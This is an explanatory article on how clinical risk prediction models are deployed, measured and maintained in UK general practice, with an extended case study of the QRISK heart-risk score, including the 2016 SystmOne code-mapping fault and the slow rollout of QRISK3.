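# Risk prediction models in primary care: how they are deployed, used and monitored

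## What a risk model is and how it reaches a consultation

A risk model is a formula or algorithm that turns facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure, symptoms and earlier diagnoses, into the probability that they have a condition now or will develop it later. The result is called a risk score and is usually a percentage. Clinicians use risk scores to help decide whom to treat, test or refer. In interviews for *Risk prediction tools in multiple long-term conditions management* (2026), by Arakelyan, Anand and colleagues, general practitioners (GPs) in Scotland named scores for heart disease, for deep vein clots and for stroke in patients with an irregular heartbeat.

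*Number of Publications on New Clinical Prediction Models* (Arshi, Wynants and colleagues, 2025) estimates that nearly 250,000 articles developing a new model had appeared by 2024. The estimate is extrapolated from a random sample of 10,660 articles, of which 222 developed a model. Few of these models are ever used in patient care. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* (2026) covered 169 studies of artificial intelligence for kidney disease. Of these, 159 gave no evidence of deployment, and none was a prospective study of the effect on care. Before a model reaches a GP's screen, somebody has to take steps that its original article may never have mentioned. They connect it to a record system, choose the score at which it flags a patient and, unless they overlook it, decide what the clinician should do next.

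### Why primary care is a hard place for prediction

Primary care is the part of a health system that patients reach first. It deals with almost any complaint, follows people over years and coordinates their care from other services. In the UK, most of it happens in GP practices, which also act as gatekeepers to hospital specialists. NHS England's *Appointments in General Practice, May 2026* (2026) puts the month's total at 30.0 million appointments. GPs carried out 44.5% of these and nurses 18.4%, so a tool available only to GPs would miss more than half of appointments.

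Most of the serious conditions worth predicting are rare among primary care patients. A UK GP diagnoses about one cancer a month, according to *Time Intervals in the Pathway to Diagnosis of Patients with Cancer* (2025), and many possible symptoms of cancer are also common in patients without it. Fatigue affects one in four patients in general practice, according to *Attributing non-specific symptoms to cancer in general practice* (2025).

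The risk of cancer varies widely by symptom. In the primary-care cohort studied in *Likelihood of breast cancer among women presenting with breast-related symptoms* (2026), none of the 588 women with breast pain alone had breast cancer, compared with about 9% of those with a lump. *Cancer incidence and competing mortality risk following 15 presenting symptoms* (2024) reports a similar contrast in the records of 1.6 million UK patients. With "red flag" symptoms, the risk of a specific cancer passed 3%, the UK threshold for urgent referral, from a relatively young age. With vaguer symptoms that do not point to one organ, the risk of any single cancer reached 3% only in older patients or not at all. Doctors hardly need a model to recognise that a lump could be cancer. A model could help most with vague symptoms, but true cases are also rarest among patients who have them.

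Clinicians also have little time. GP consultations in the UK, in person or by telephone, averaged 8.2 to 8.5 minutes from 2011 to 2019, according to *Trends in clinical workload in UK primary care 2005–2019* (2024). A tool that takes two minutes to fill in would use about a quarter of that. *Association of Primary Care Visit Length With Potentially Inappropriate Prescribing* (2023) reports a longer average of 18 minutes for American visits, but also cites an estimate that a clinician would need 27 hours a day to give a typical list of patients all the care that guidelines recommend. *Electronic Health Record Time Allocation Among Primary Care Clinicians* (2025) found that work on the electronic record already took up 35% of an in-person visit in the US veterans' clinics studied.

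An electronic health record (EHR) is the software in which a practice keeps its patients' coded diagnoses, tests, prescriptions and notes. Staff enter the codes to look after patients and, in part, to get the practice paid. Neither purpose requires the records to be as complete as a risk model assumes. If a record has no code for a family history of heart disease, the patient may have said there was none, or nobody may have asked.

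One GP told Arakelyan and colleagues about running the electronic frailty index, a score that software computes from the coded record, on the practice's own patients. The index classed 40 of them as severely frail. The GP reassessed those 40 using two clinical frailty scales and judged that about eight belonged in that group. The GP thought the index gave heavy weight to age and the number of long-term conditions, and did not account for how well patients were managing those conditions. This is one doctor's account of one practice, but it shows how a score can summarise the coded record fairly and still describe patients poorly.

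### Regression and machine learning

Some risk models are regressions, which typically multiply each input by a fixed weight, add up the results and convert the total into a probability. Anyone who has the equation can therefore check a score by hand. Other models come from machine learning, in which a program finds its own, often much more complex, patterns in the data. A random forest, for instance, combines the predictions of many decision trees. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* (Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues, 2025) covers 56 models that health services had put into use, including 16 random forests and 15 logistic regressions.

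The two kinds of model share most of their deployment problems. Both need inputs that may be missing from the patient's record, both need someone to act on the result, and both go out of date. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) recommends the same performance measures whichever method produced the model.

The differences are matters of degree, starting with the number of inputs. One random forest in the Saelmans review used 9,614. A programmer has to find each input in the EHR and keep finding it after every software change. Saelmans and colleagues think that models with few inputs are easier to install and easier for clinicians to understand. This is plausible, but they looked only at models that were installed, so they couldn't compare them with models that weren't.

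Machine-learning models can also be opaque. A GP can see that a regression gave a high score because of age and smoking, but may not be able to see why a large machine-learning model did. Arshi and colleagues argue that this makes rigorous validation even more important. However, a regression is transparent only if its developers publish it, and just 37 of the 109 regression articles in Arshi and colleagues' sample presented the final model.

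Regression and machine-learning models also differ in how they are updated. A team can often adjust an ageing regression by changing a few numbers. Retraining a machine-learning model on newer data may change any patient's score, and the result is in effect a new model that needs its own checks.

### Measuring a model: a worked example

Suppose a tool checks the records of 10,000 patients, 1% of whom have the disease it looks for. It flags 80% of the patients who have the disease (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of those who don't unflagged (its specificity).

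| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 990 | 1,070 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 8,910 | 8,930 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The tool finds 80 of the 100 cases. It also flags 10% of the 9,900 healthy patients, which is 990 people. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who have the disease, is 80 divided by 1,070, or 7.5%. A clinician will therefore find about one case in every 13 flagged patients. Still, a flag raises a patient's probability of disease from 1% to 7.5%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to 0.2%. Whether 7.5% is high enough depends on the next step, since it may well justify a blood test but would not justify an operation.

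The PPV is low mainly because the disease is rare. If 10% of the same 10,000 patients had the disease, the tool would correctly flag 800 patients and wrongly flag 900, for a PPV of 47%. So a model that hospital doctors find useful can overwhelm a GP with false alarms, even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

In practice those two figures usually change as well. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* that hospital patients tend to have advanced, obvious disease, while primary care sees more people near the borderline, whom any test is more likely to misclassify. In their hypothetical example, a GP is considering a new test for bacterial infection, which 10% of the GP's patients have. A study comparing infected patients from a hospital ear, nose and throat clinic with controls from the orthopaedic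 clinic reported 97% for both sensitivity and specificity, so a positive result would mean a 78% chance of infection. A study in the general population reported a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, which would make the chance 50%.

A risk model produces a probability, and someone has to set the threshold at or above which it flags a patient. A lower threshold catches more cases but raises more false alarms. Van Calster and colleagues argue that choosing the threshold is a medical decision that no statistical formula can settle. A threshold of 10% means that the user will accept up to nine false positives for each true one. The UK's 3% threshold for urgent cancer referral means accepting up to about 32. People can reasonably disagree about such trade-offs. When clinicians from several countries discussed how likely cancer should be before a woman with an ovarian tumour has the more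 extensive operation, their thresholds ranged from 5% to 40%.

Discrimination is a model's ability to give higher scores to patients who have the outcome it predicts than to patients who don't. The usual measure is the c-statistic, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed risk. If a model is well calibrated, about 10 in 100 patients given a 10% risk will have the outcome.

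A model can discriminate well but be poorly calibrated, because the c-statistic depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every prediction by 100 would leave the c-statistic unchanged, although no patient would then reach the threshold for treatment. Saelmans and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that overestimates risk, adding ten percentage points for everyone at low risk despite an excellent c-statistic of 0.9. With a threshold of 10%, it would flag a patient whose true risk is 0.1%, because their score would be 10.1%. Advice tied to a fixed percentage therefore needs good calibration, but a practice that calls in the 50 highest-scoring patients on a list needs only the order to be right. Yet developers had checked calibration when building only 18 of the 56 models in the Saelmans review.

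### The path from data to consultation

Developers begin by choosing an outcome and the data in which to study it. The data must capture the outcome reliably, and a clinician must be able to do something about it. Emergency hospital admissions, for example, are easy to count, but it is less obvious what a GP should do for a patient who is likely to have one. When the outcome is a diagnosis code, the model learns to predict who receives the code, and people with undiagnosed disease count as healthy. Usher-Smith and colleagues advise developers to use data from the population in which the tool will be used.

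The next stage is development, in which the team fits the model and estimates how well it works. A model nearly always performs better on the data used to fit it than on other data, because it has partly fitted chance patterns in the original data. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, showed the size of the problem by repeatedly building a model of death after injury on samples of different sizes from one large trial. The c-statistic was 0.815 in the full data, but in small samples the apparent value, measured on the same sample used to build the model, ranged from 0.7 to just under 1.

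External validation tests the finished model on patients from another place or period. Only 15 of the 56 deployed models that Saelmans and colleagues found had been externally validated. Validation sometimes comes after a model is already in use. They cite a machine-learning model from Epic, a large US supplier of record software, that many American hospitals had installed before it performed poorly in an external validation. Collins and colleagues dislike the phrase "validated model" because it sounds like approval for use, when performance will vary between places and over time however many tests a model has passed.

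Next, a programmer has to map each of the model's inputs to codes in the record. "Diabetes" becomes a list of codes, and "blood pressure" becomes a rule about which reading to take, how old it may be and what to use if there is none. The researchers made these choices for their own data set, and the supplier of the GP software makes them again for a different system. A mistake in the mapping doesn't affect the published validation but can make any score wrong, as English practices found with the heart-risk score QRISK.

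The score then has to reach somebody. There are four common routes:

- An embedded score runs inside the EHR, takes its inputs from the record and appears on the patient's page or when the clinician opens it. It costs little time, but is easy to overlook.
- A pop-up alert also runs inside the EHR, and interrupts the clinician when a patient crosses the threshold. An out-of-hours GP told Arakelyan and colleagues that warnings about drugs for older patients appear so regularly that doctors often ignore them. The usual name for this is alert fatigue.
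- A ranked patient list comes from running the model over all the practice's records, outside any consultation. Staff can then review or invite those at the top.
- A web calculator sits on a website, and the user types in the inputs. It needs no agreement with a software supplier, and it works only when someone remembers to open it.

Of the 56 models in the Saelmans review, 35 ran inside a hospital information system, 18 were web applications and three were decision aids for patients. Only five of the 56 came from primary care, perhaps partly because the review excluded models that estimate when an event will happen, which include the best-known heart-risk scores.

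*Why aren't they used?* (Derksen, Le Noury and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier systematic review of diagnostic decision support, software that advises a clinician about a particular patient. Tools used during the consultation improved the quality of referrals but did not make them more appropriate. Tools used outside it, such as patient lists, looked more promising and in some studies shortened the time to diagnostic evaluation. However, one GP asked what the legal position would be if patients learned that the practice had held a list showing their risk and done nothing.

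Complaints that tools lengthen visits are easier to find than measurements of the effect. In one US observational study summarised in *Workload and workflow implications* (2023), visits averaged 27.7 minutes when doctors used the record in the examination room and 23.9 minutes when they did not, while using a health risk assessment made no difference to length. Doctors may open the record more often for complicated patients, whose visits would take longer anyway.

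Once a score is delivered, it still needs to be linked to an action, such as ordering a test, discussing a drug or referring the patient to a clinic that will accept them. One GP in the Scottish interviews said that a prediction without help in managing it is another burden for a practice with no spare capacity. Another wanted any new tool to come with an intervention that was easy to access and involved little paperwork. Patients were concerned about whether anyone would talk the number through with them or simply present the statistics.

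Van Calster and colleagues are firm that discrimination and calibration, which measure a model's accuracy, cannot show whether using it benefits patients. The strongest evidence of benefit comes from a trial of the tool's effect, which in primary care is often a cluster randomised trial that assigns whole practices to use the tool or not. Saelmans and colleagues found some assessment of impact for 38 of the 56 models they reviewed, but no pragmatic randomised trial for any of them. Eleven of the assessments looked back at existing data. Eight compared outcomes before and after the tool was introduced, a design that makes it hard to separate the tool's effect from the effects of other changes over the same period. The reviewers interpret the results as a sign that models can improve care, but they concede that studies of tools that made no difference may not have been published, which is a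 good reason to give their interpretation less weight.

Monitoring is the last stage, and it is ongoing. Patients, treatments and coding habits change, so a model's predictions become less accurate over time. The simplest fix is recalibration, which adjusts the outputs to match observed risk without rebuilding the model. Seven of the 56 models had been updated. The time between development and update was reported for only one of them, and was two years.

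### Barriers to use, and what a tool should offer

Many tools stall along this path. A UK survey that Derksen and colleagues cite found that only 17% of practices used cancer decision-support tools, although the tools were available. In *Enabling digital multifactorial risk assessment in primary care*, Taylor, Peek and colleagues (2026) looked for the reasons through an umbrella review, which is a review of existing reviews. They identified 15 barriers from 12 reviews, seven of which were specifically about primary care.

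Eleven of the 12 reviews reported poor integration with EHRs and with the way clinicians work. Staff had to enter data by hand when a tool did not draw on the record, which they found slow and prone to error. Tools that were built in showed too many pop-ups, and at the wrong moments. Nine reviews reported negative views of the tools, including low trust in the output and fear of too many referrals. Seven reported that clinicians lacked the knowledge or skills to use the tools, and six that using a tool in the consultation interfered with the interaction between doctor and patient. Only three mentioned worries that nobody maintained the tools.

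These counts show how often each barrier appears in the literature, but they are weak evidence of how much it reduces use. Eleven of the 12 reviews concentrated on health professionals, who notice a clumsy screen at once but may never learn that a model has drifted. Taylor and colleagues also searched only one database, and many of the tools in the underlying studies gave advice without calculating risk.

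They used a workshop, a survey and online meetings to turn the barriers into a list of 14 features that a tool should have. Its developers should design it with clinicians and the public to meet a real clinical need, test its predictions before release, report the methods openly and explain how missing data affect the scores. They must show that it works in real conditions, record its effect on workflow and any unintended consequences, and monitor and update it after release. Users should get training, technical support and a way to send feedback. The tool must comply with the law on medical devices and data, and should use computing power sparingly.

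The wording on EHR integration, the subject of the most frequent complaint, is softer: a tool "should strive to be" integrated. Taylor and colleagues chose the phrase because developers cannot meet every requirement at the start, and integration also depends on the companies that own the record systems. They set no minimum accuracy and left the cost entry empty because both depend on the tool. The Scottish GPs had asked for a score to come with a defined action and the staff time to carry it out, but none of the 14 features explicitly requires this.

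## QRISK in England: a heart-risk score in GP software and on the web

QRISK estimates the chance that a person will develop cardiovascular disease within the next ten years. English practices use it mainly to decide whom to offer a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. Staff can run it inside the practice's record system or type the patient's details into a public website. From 2009 to 2016, one of the versions built into record systems gave some patients wrong scores, but the website did not.

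### From GP records to a ten-year risk

The data behind QRISK come from QResearch, a database of records from practices that use EMIS, one of the main GP record systems in England. Julia Hippisley-Cox's team published the first version in 2007. *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms to estimate future risk* (Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle, 2017) describes QRISK3, the version that England's guideline body NICE now recommends. The study used data from 1,309 practices, with a random three quarters used to build the model and the rest to test it.

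The group used to build QRISK included 7.89 million people aged 25 to 84 who had no cardiovascular disease and took no statins at the start. The team then looked for the first record of coronary heart disease, a stroke caused by a blocked artery, or a transient ischaemic attack (a "mini-stroke"). A code in the GP, hospital or death record counted, and 363,565 people had one. For about a quarter of them, the code appeared only in the GP record, so QRISK partly predicts what GPs record.

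Only 28.5% of women and 24.6% of men had all four of body mass index, cholesterol ratio, blood pressure and smoking status recorded. The team filled in missing values by multiple imputation, which estimates each value several times from the patient's other data and combines the results. The team did not impute diagnoses, so it assumed, for example, that a patient without a code for rheumatoid arthritis did not have the disease.

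Half the patients had less than 4.4 years of follow-up, because people move, die or join a practice late. A survival model copes with this by using each patient for as long as the records cover them. QRISK uses a Cox model, a type of regression that works with the hazard, the rate at which people who are still free of the disease develop it. Each risk factor multiplies the hazard by a fixed amount, although for some factors the amount changes with age. Women and men have separate equations, and both have the same general form:

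**10-year risk = 1 − S₀^exp(LP)**

S₀ is the share of reference patients who stay free of cardiovascular disease for ten years. LP, the linear predictor, is the weighted sum of the inputs, each measured as its difference from a reference value. The model first transforms age and body mass index, because risk does not rise with them in a straight line. The exponential of LP is the ratio of the patient's hazard to the reference patient's.

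For women, S₀ is 0.98888 in the source code published by ClinRisk, which owns the algorithm. The reference woman is white, does not smoke, has none of the listed conditions and is average on everything else, including age (about 43). Her LP is zero, so her risk is 1 − 0.98888, or 1.1%.

One example is a white woman of 64 who has never smoked. She has rheumatoid arthritis, a systolic blood pressure (the upper figure) of 140 and a total-to-HDL cholesterol ratio of 4.5. Her weight, the deprivation of her area and the variability of her blood pressure are average.

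| Input | Added to LP |
|---|---|
| Age 64 | 1.883 |
| Systolic blood pressure 140, adjusted for age | 0.152 |
| Cholesterol ratio 4.5 | 0.157 |
| Rheumatoid arthritis | 0.214 |
| Everything else | 0 |
| Total | 2.406 |

The exponential of 2.406 is 11.09, so her hazard is about 11 times the reference woman's. Raising 0.98888 to the power 11.09 gives 0.883, so her ten-year risk is 1 − 0.883, or 11.7%. More than three quarters of the total comes from her age.

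If the software overlooks the code for her arthritis, LP falls to 2.192, the multiplier to 8.95 and the risk to 9.5%. This takes her from above the 10% treatment threshold to below it, and the new figure looks just as plausible as the old one.

### What each version added

QRISK2 followed in 2008 and added ethnicity, type 2 diabetes, rheumatoid arthritis, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) and chronic kidney disease. According to *Do population-level risk prediction models that use routinely collected health data reliably predict individual risks?*, its developers used data from 355 QResearch practices, and a validation used data from 364 practices in a different database. The developers then refitted QRISK2 every year. They also widened its age range from 35–74 to 25–84 and increased the number of smoking categories from two to five.

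QRISK3 broadened its definition of kidney disease to include the milder stage 3 and added migraine, corticosteroids, lupus, atypical antipsychotics, severe mental illness, erectile dysfunction and variation between blood pressure readings. Corticosteroid use raised the hazard by 82% in women and 58% in men, and lupus more than doubled it in women. HIV was also considered, but its effect did not reach the team's standard for statistical significance.

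The additions changed little across the population. The c-statistic was 0.88 in women and 0.86 in men for both QRISK2 and QRISK3. These values are high partly because the age range was 25 to 84, and it is easy to rank an 80-year-old above a 30-year-old. Among people with type 2 diabetes, the c-statistic was only 0.70. In the test practices, QRISK2 put 458,263 people at a risk of 10% or more. The new conditions moved 2.4% of them below 10%, and moved 0.5% of the people QRISK2 had put below 10% above that threshold. NHS Health Check's *QRISK®3 Explained* (2021) gives a typical case, a 58-year-old white man with severe mental illness who takes an atypical antipsychotic. QRISK2 puts his risk at 9.1% and QRISK3 puts it at 10.4%.

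In 2024 Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and colleagues published QR4 in *Development and validation of a new algorithm for improved cardiovascular risk prediction*. They built it on records of almost 10 million adults in England from 2010 to 2021. Its new predictors are chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease), learning disability, Down syndrome, cancers of the lung, brain, blood and mouth, and, for women, pre-eclampsia and postnatal depression. In records from Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, the c-statistic rose from 0.831 with QRISK3 to 0.835 with QR4 in women, and from 0.812 to 0.814 in men.

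QR4 also allows for competing risks, since a patient who dies of something else can no longer have a heart attack. The way the two papers handled such deaths may partly explain why their findings on QRISK3 seem to conflict. In the 2017 paper, QRISK3's average prediction was too low, at 4.7% against an observed 5.8% in women and 6.4% against 7.5% in men. In the 2024 paper, it was too high for the patients at greatest risk. The 2017 method for calculating observed risk treated people who died of other causes as if they had left the study. The 2024 method did not, which lowers the observed risk, most of all among older people. The 2024 paper's records also cover different years.

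Replacing QRISK3 with QR4 would move 81,146 people in the English test group of 3.2 million below the 10% threshold and 3,554 above it. The team also refitted QRISK3's inputs to the newer records, without accounting for competing risks. Switching from that refitted model to QR4 moved 16,859 people across the threshold, compared with 84,700 when switching from the original QRISK3. Most of the change therefore seems to come from the newer data, and much less from the conditions added in QR4. NIHR Evidence, a service of England's public health-research funder, presented QR4 in July 2025 as "QRISK4", but NICE still recommended QRISK3.

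### From a score to a statin

NICE wants practices to search for people at risk instead of waiting for them to make an appointment. Its recommendations, reproduced by Patient.info, say practices should first estimate risk from data already in patients' records, then prioritise people with an estimate of 10% or more for a full assessment. The full assessment uses QRISK3 and is for people aged 25 to 84 without cardiovascular disease, including those with type 2 diabetes.

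If a patient's risk is 10% or more, doctors first offer help with diet, exercise and smoking, and then a statin if that is not enough or not suitable. Until 2014 the threshold for a statin was 20%. Pulse, a magazine for GPs, reported in 2023 that NICE had drafted advice lowering the risk at which doctors may consider the drug, so a risk just below 10% does not rule out treatment.

People who already have cardiovascular disease, type 1 diabetes or inherited very high cholesterol should not have a score, because they count as high risk without one. NICE's *Identifying adults who are likely to be at high risk* (2025) lists other groups whose score is likely to be too low, including people treated for HIV, people who have recently stopped smoking and people already on drugs for blood pressure or cholesterol. Clinicians are supposed to bear this in mind when a score falls near the threshold, but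 they can do so only if the score they see is the one QRISK would produce.

### The SystmOne fault

The company TPP had built QRISK2 into SystmOne, its GP record system, which about 2,600 practices were using in 2016. The calculator filled in its fields from the patient's record, and practices could also run it on their whole patient list to find people at high risk.

QRISK2's lists of codes used Read 2, a dictionary that gives every diagnosis a short code, because the research data did. SystmOne used a later dictionary, CTV3, so every code that counted as, say, atrial fibrillation had to be translated from Read 2 to CTV3, which is called code mapping. Patients score too low if the translated list lacks a code in their record that should count, and too high if it includes one that shouldn't.

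In Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016), TPP said that the tool had lacked some clinical codes before TPP integrated it, and that errors in mapping Read 2 codes to CTV3 then made the problem worse. The article includes no reply from ClinRisk, and TPP did not say which conditions were involved. Scores dating back to 2009 could be wrong.

*In full*, a letter to practices from Geddes, NHS England's head of primary care commissioning, dates the discovery of the error to April 2016. GP leaders told Pulse that pop-up messages had already warned of possible inaccuracy for some months (*Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors*). On 29 April, while the calculator was still running, GPs learned the size of the error and received lists of affected patients, which at first covered only scores since October 2015. In May the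 UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), directed TPP to switch the calculator off, and anyone who opened it saw an error message and a pointer to the website. The MHRA also began investigating whether other SystmOne tools had the same fault and whether this one should have stayed active for so long.

TPP then made new code mappings with help from the MHRA and the national body for health data. On 9 June the MHRA (2016) announced that TPP had fixed the problem. The agency said the overall risk to patients was low and told them to keep taking their medicines. The next day TPP estimated that the problem had affected 260,000 to 270,000 patients, or about 100 per practice.

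Every one of those patients needed a review, although TPP expected GPs to do most of the work at a desk. SystmOne produced reports that sorted patients into groups, and NHS England's clinical directors suggested an order for working through them:

1. People not on statins whose score had been below 20% and was now 20% or more, together with people who had scored below 20% despite a condition that calls for a statin whatever the score.
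2. People not on statins who had gone from below 10% to between 10% and 20%.
3. People on statins who had gone from 10% or more to below 10%.
4. People with untreated high blood pressure who had gone from below 20% to 20% or more, the level at which guidance at the time advised drugs for milder cases.

The reports could not isolate the effect of the fault because they compared the old score with a new one based on the patient's current data. A patient first scored in 2010 was six years older when the new score was calculated. The new score could also be higher because of a new diagnosis, or lower because a statin had worked.

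The third group, patients already taking a statin, was the hardest to deal with. Statins lower cholesterol, so doctors couldn't tell from a patient's current score of 8%, for example, what it would be without the drug. Geddes attached advice that doctors should acknowledge this to patients, who could then stay on the statin, or stop it and have their risk checked every year. Some of these patients may have taken a daily tablet for years because of a translation error, but recalculating their scores could not identify which ones.

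NHS England also arranged to trace patients who had moved to practices with other software, and promised to look at compensation for the extra work. TPP said that the errors were mostly small and that only a "handful" of patients had crossed a treatment threshold and would need to see their GP again. That may well be true, since a small error changes treatment only for patients near a threshold. But "low risk" was a clinical judgement about the whole group, and neither the regulator's statement nor the letter to practices gives the number of patients who missed a statin they should have had, or of any heart attacks among them.

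### Why the website was unaffected, and how a comparison could have exposed the fault

SystmOne's copy of the equation worked correctly. The errors arose earlier, when the software converted codes in the patient's record into answers such as "atrial fibrillation: yes". The website doesn't perform this step, because the user reads the notes or asks the patient and then ticks the box. Clinicians could also avoid it in SystmOne by clearing the calculator and entering everything by hand. Practices could therefore have noticed the fault at any time after 2009 by scoring the same patient twice, once with the automatic entries and once with answers entered by hand.

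ClinRisk's terms for its published QRISK3 code make users responsible for confirming that their copy gives the same results as the original. ClinRisk warns that inaccurate versions can lead to the wrong patients getting the wrong treatment. The obvious check is to enter the same inputs into both calculators. SystmOne would probably have passed, because its calculator worked correctly when data were entered manually.

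To catch mapping errors, a test has to start with the patient record. A tester creates a fictional patient for each code that should count, lets the embedded tool fill itself in, and notes the score. A clinician then reads the same record and enters its contents into the website. Any difference between the two scores needs an explanation. Each code needs its own patient because a random sample could miss an error. About 1% of women in the QRISK3 data had rheumatoid arthritis, so a random sample of 100 women would include one on average, and the software might translate her code correctly even if it mistranslated others for the same condition.

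The two calculators may also give different results for harmless reasons. They may use different versions of QRISK, different blood pressure readings or different deprivation scores for the same postcode, or they may handle missing values differently. *Cardiometabolic health, prescribed antipsychotics and health-related quality of life* reports leaving old or missing results blank on the QRISK2 website, which replaced them with values predicted from the patient's age, sex and ethnicity. Unless the tester checks for these differences first, mapping errors will be hard to distinguish from harmless discrepancies.

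A public transcription of QRISK3 shows how easily weights can be attached to the wrong variables. Beale (2021), in *qRisk3-2017*, rewrote ClinRisk's code in a form that clinicians could read and maintain. It is an unfinished demonstration, and it reproduces the weights used in the worked example above. But its ethnicity labels are one row out, so white patients receive the weight meant for Indian patients. That error alone would raise the 64-year-old's risk from 11.7% to 15.1%. The draft also attaches the cholesterol ratio's weight to rheumatoid arthritis, probably because the original code names the ratio "rati", so the cholesterol result has no effect on the score. In the men's equation, the weight for blood pressure is repeated as the weight for blood pressure variability. A reader could easily miss these errors among so many long decimals, but comparing the scores of a few patients with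 the website's results would expose them.

### Why QRISK3 was slow to enter GP software

QRISK3 appeared in 2017, but for the first few years software suppliers had little reason to add it quickly, because NICE's guideline still named QRISK2 and a revision was not due until 2023. The record system Vision had nevertheless begun to include QRISK3 by August 2021. *QRISK3 CVD Risk Calculator*, Cegedim Healthcare's guide to Vision's tool for English practices, describes a calculator that takes data from the patient's record and saves the score back to it.

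EMIS, by contrast, told practices in November 2022 that it would remove even QRISK2 the following March. It told Pulse that the problem was again with codes. English general practice had moved to a newer coding system, SNOMED CT, but the embedded QRISK2 still looked for the older Read codes, so it might count a patient as healthy if their diagnosis had only a newer code. EMIS was also worried about complying with changing rules on medical devices.

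GPs objected that without the embedded tool they would have to type everything into the website. NHS England and ClinRisk compared the two sets of codes and found "discrepancies". They judged that the clinical risk was low and outweighed by the benefit of keeping the tool, according to Pulse's *EMIS to continue offering QRisk until next year* (2023). EMIS kept QRISK2 with a weakness similar to the one in SystmOne, but this time the people responsible knew about it in advance and accepted it openly.

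When NICE recommended QRISK3 in 2023, it let practices keep using QRISK2 until their software was updated, except for patients with a condition that only QRISK3 counts. For those patients, NHS England told GPs to use the website if necessary. Clinicians therefore have to remember which conditions those are and leave the record system in the middle of a consultation. Carolyn Chew-Graham, a GP and professor at Keele University, told Pulse that clinicians did not have time to do this.

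In January 2024 NHS England drafted a requirement for suppliers, *Calculate QRISK®3 Scores* (2024). Suppliers can either send the patient's data to a calculation service run by the charity Endeavour Health or program the equation themselves. Either way, the score must go into the patient's record, and the supplier must show that its product is a registered medical device. The draft sets no compliance date and provides no funding.

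A year later a joint committee of GP organisations complained to NHS England that nothing had happened, "apparently because of concerns about funding and liability". Pulse's *Ongoing QRISK calculator saga impacting patient safety and GP workload, BMA warns* summarises the letter, in which the committee reported that, as a result, clinicians who wanted a QRISK3 score had to enter 22 items on the website. In 2023/24, six years after QRISK3 came out, QRISK2 still produced 92% of scores, about 8 million. The other 8% came from people using the QRISK3 website.

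Suppliers' incentives help explain why the dispute lasted. A supplier that embeds QRISK3 pays for the work and may have to answer for any wrong score. Linking to the website instead avoids most of the cost and leaves the practice to type in the data and take responsibility for its accuracy.

Ardens, a company that makes templates for both EMIS and SystmOne, decided against embedding QRISK3, citing the 2016 fault and the extra work it had caused practices. It believed that it could not adequately reduce the risks of running complex calculations on very specific codes inside those systems. The caution is reasonable, but the alternatives Ardens offers also have problems. It directs users to the website or to the QRISK2 calculators already built into the two systems. Ardens itself warns of human error when using the website. The built-in calculators also depend on code mapping, and one of them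 is the tool that failed in 2016.

In September 2025 QRISK2 disappeared from EMIS. The British Medical Association, the doctors' union, protested, and the calculator seemed to be back by the middle of the month. Neither Optum, which had bought EMIS in 2023, nor NHS England explained the interruption to Pulse. Optum said it was discussing QRISK3 with NHS England, and NHS England said it was talking to suppliers. Vision's users lost both of their embedded calculators at about the same time, and INPS's *Vision+ QRISK2 & QRISK3 Calculators Not Available* (2025) confirmed on 12 September that they were working again. INPS had also reported in September 2022 that the same calculators were failing to load after a software update. Vision's users could use the website during both interruptions.

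### Where practices stood in late 2026

Practices still had no common way of calculating QRISK3 in December 2026. Under NICE's 2025 standard, they should use QRISK3, or QRISK2 where their software doesn't include the newer version. NHS England's requirement was still a draft with no date. Clinicians' options therefore depended on which products their practice had bought. Vision had QRISK3 built in, while EMIS and SystmOne had QRISK2, and most of their users needed the website or an add-on for QRISK3.

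Primary Care IT, a supplier of templates, released the main add-on for EMIS in 2025 for its own customers, according to its *December 2025* (2025) newsletter. The company had already offered QRISK3 in a separate online-consultation platform, which Agilio Software's *QRISK®3 comes to OneContact* (2023) announced in March 2023. That platform takes the data from the clinical system, calculates the score and sends it back as a code.

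Primary Care IT's *QRISK3 Calculation in EMIS*, the guide to the newer tool, calls it a "limited version" under a special licence. The guide is unusually open about how codes are mapped. If someone's latest code is "never smoked" but an earlier one is "smoker", the calculator uses the earlier one. It ignores the code "non smoker" because the phrase might describe a person who gave up. When the software has found a condition, it displays a line of text saying so, and if the text is missing the clinician must tick a box. The guide warns users not to rely on the date column beside the box, where they would normally look, because a date can appear for a condition that isn't included in the score and be missing for one that is.

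QRISK3 also uses a measure of blood pressure variability, the standard deviation of the patient's systolic readings over five years. The website leaves the user to supply this figure, and according to Primary Care IT most people leave the box blank, which counts as zero. The EMIS tool has one button that enters zero and another that estimates the figure from the highest reading, the lowest reading and the number of readings. In a check on 350,000 patients, the estimate was within three units of the true standard deviation for 95% of them. The second button always gives a higher score, so two careful clinicians can record different QRISK3 scores for the same patient on the same day. For the woman in the worked example, entering zero would lower the risk from 11.7% to 10.9%, and a patient closer to the treatment threshold could fall below it.

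In January 2026, the NHS was also still testing NHS Health Check online, a service in which patients answer the questions themselves. Its *Release notes* (NHS, 2025) show that it uses Endeavour's service to calculate QRISK3.

### Web calculators against embedded tools

The most obvious argument for embedding the score in GP software is that it saves time. Hussain Gandhi, a GP in Nottingham, estimated for Pulse that manual entry would add about 30 seconds per patient. He based this on experience with a similar calculator for osteoporosis, and it looks optimistic for entering 22 items. Even so, 30 seconds for each of the 8 million QRISK2 scores in 2023/24 would take about 67,000 hours. Gandhi worried more that practices would stop calculating the score.

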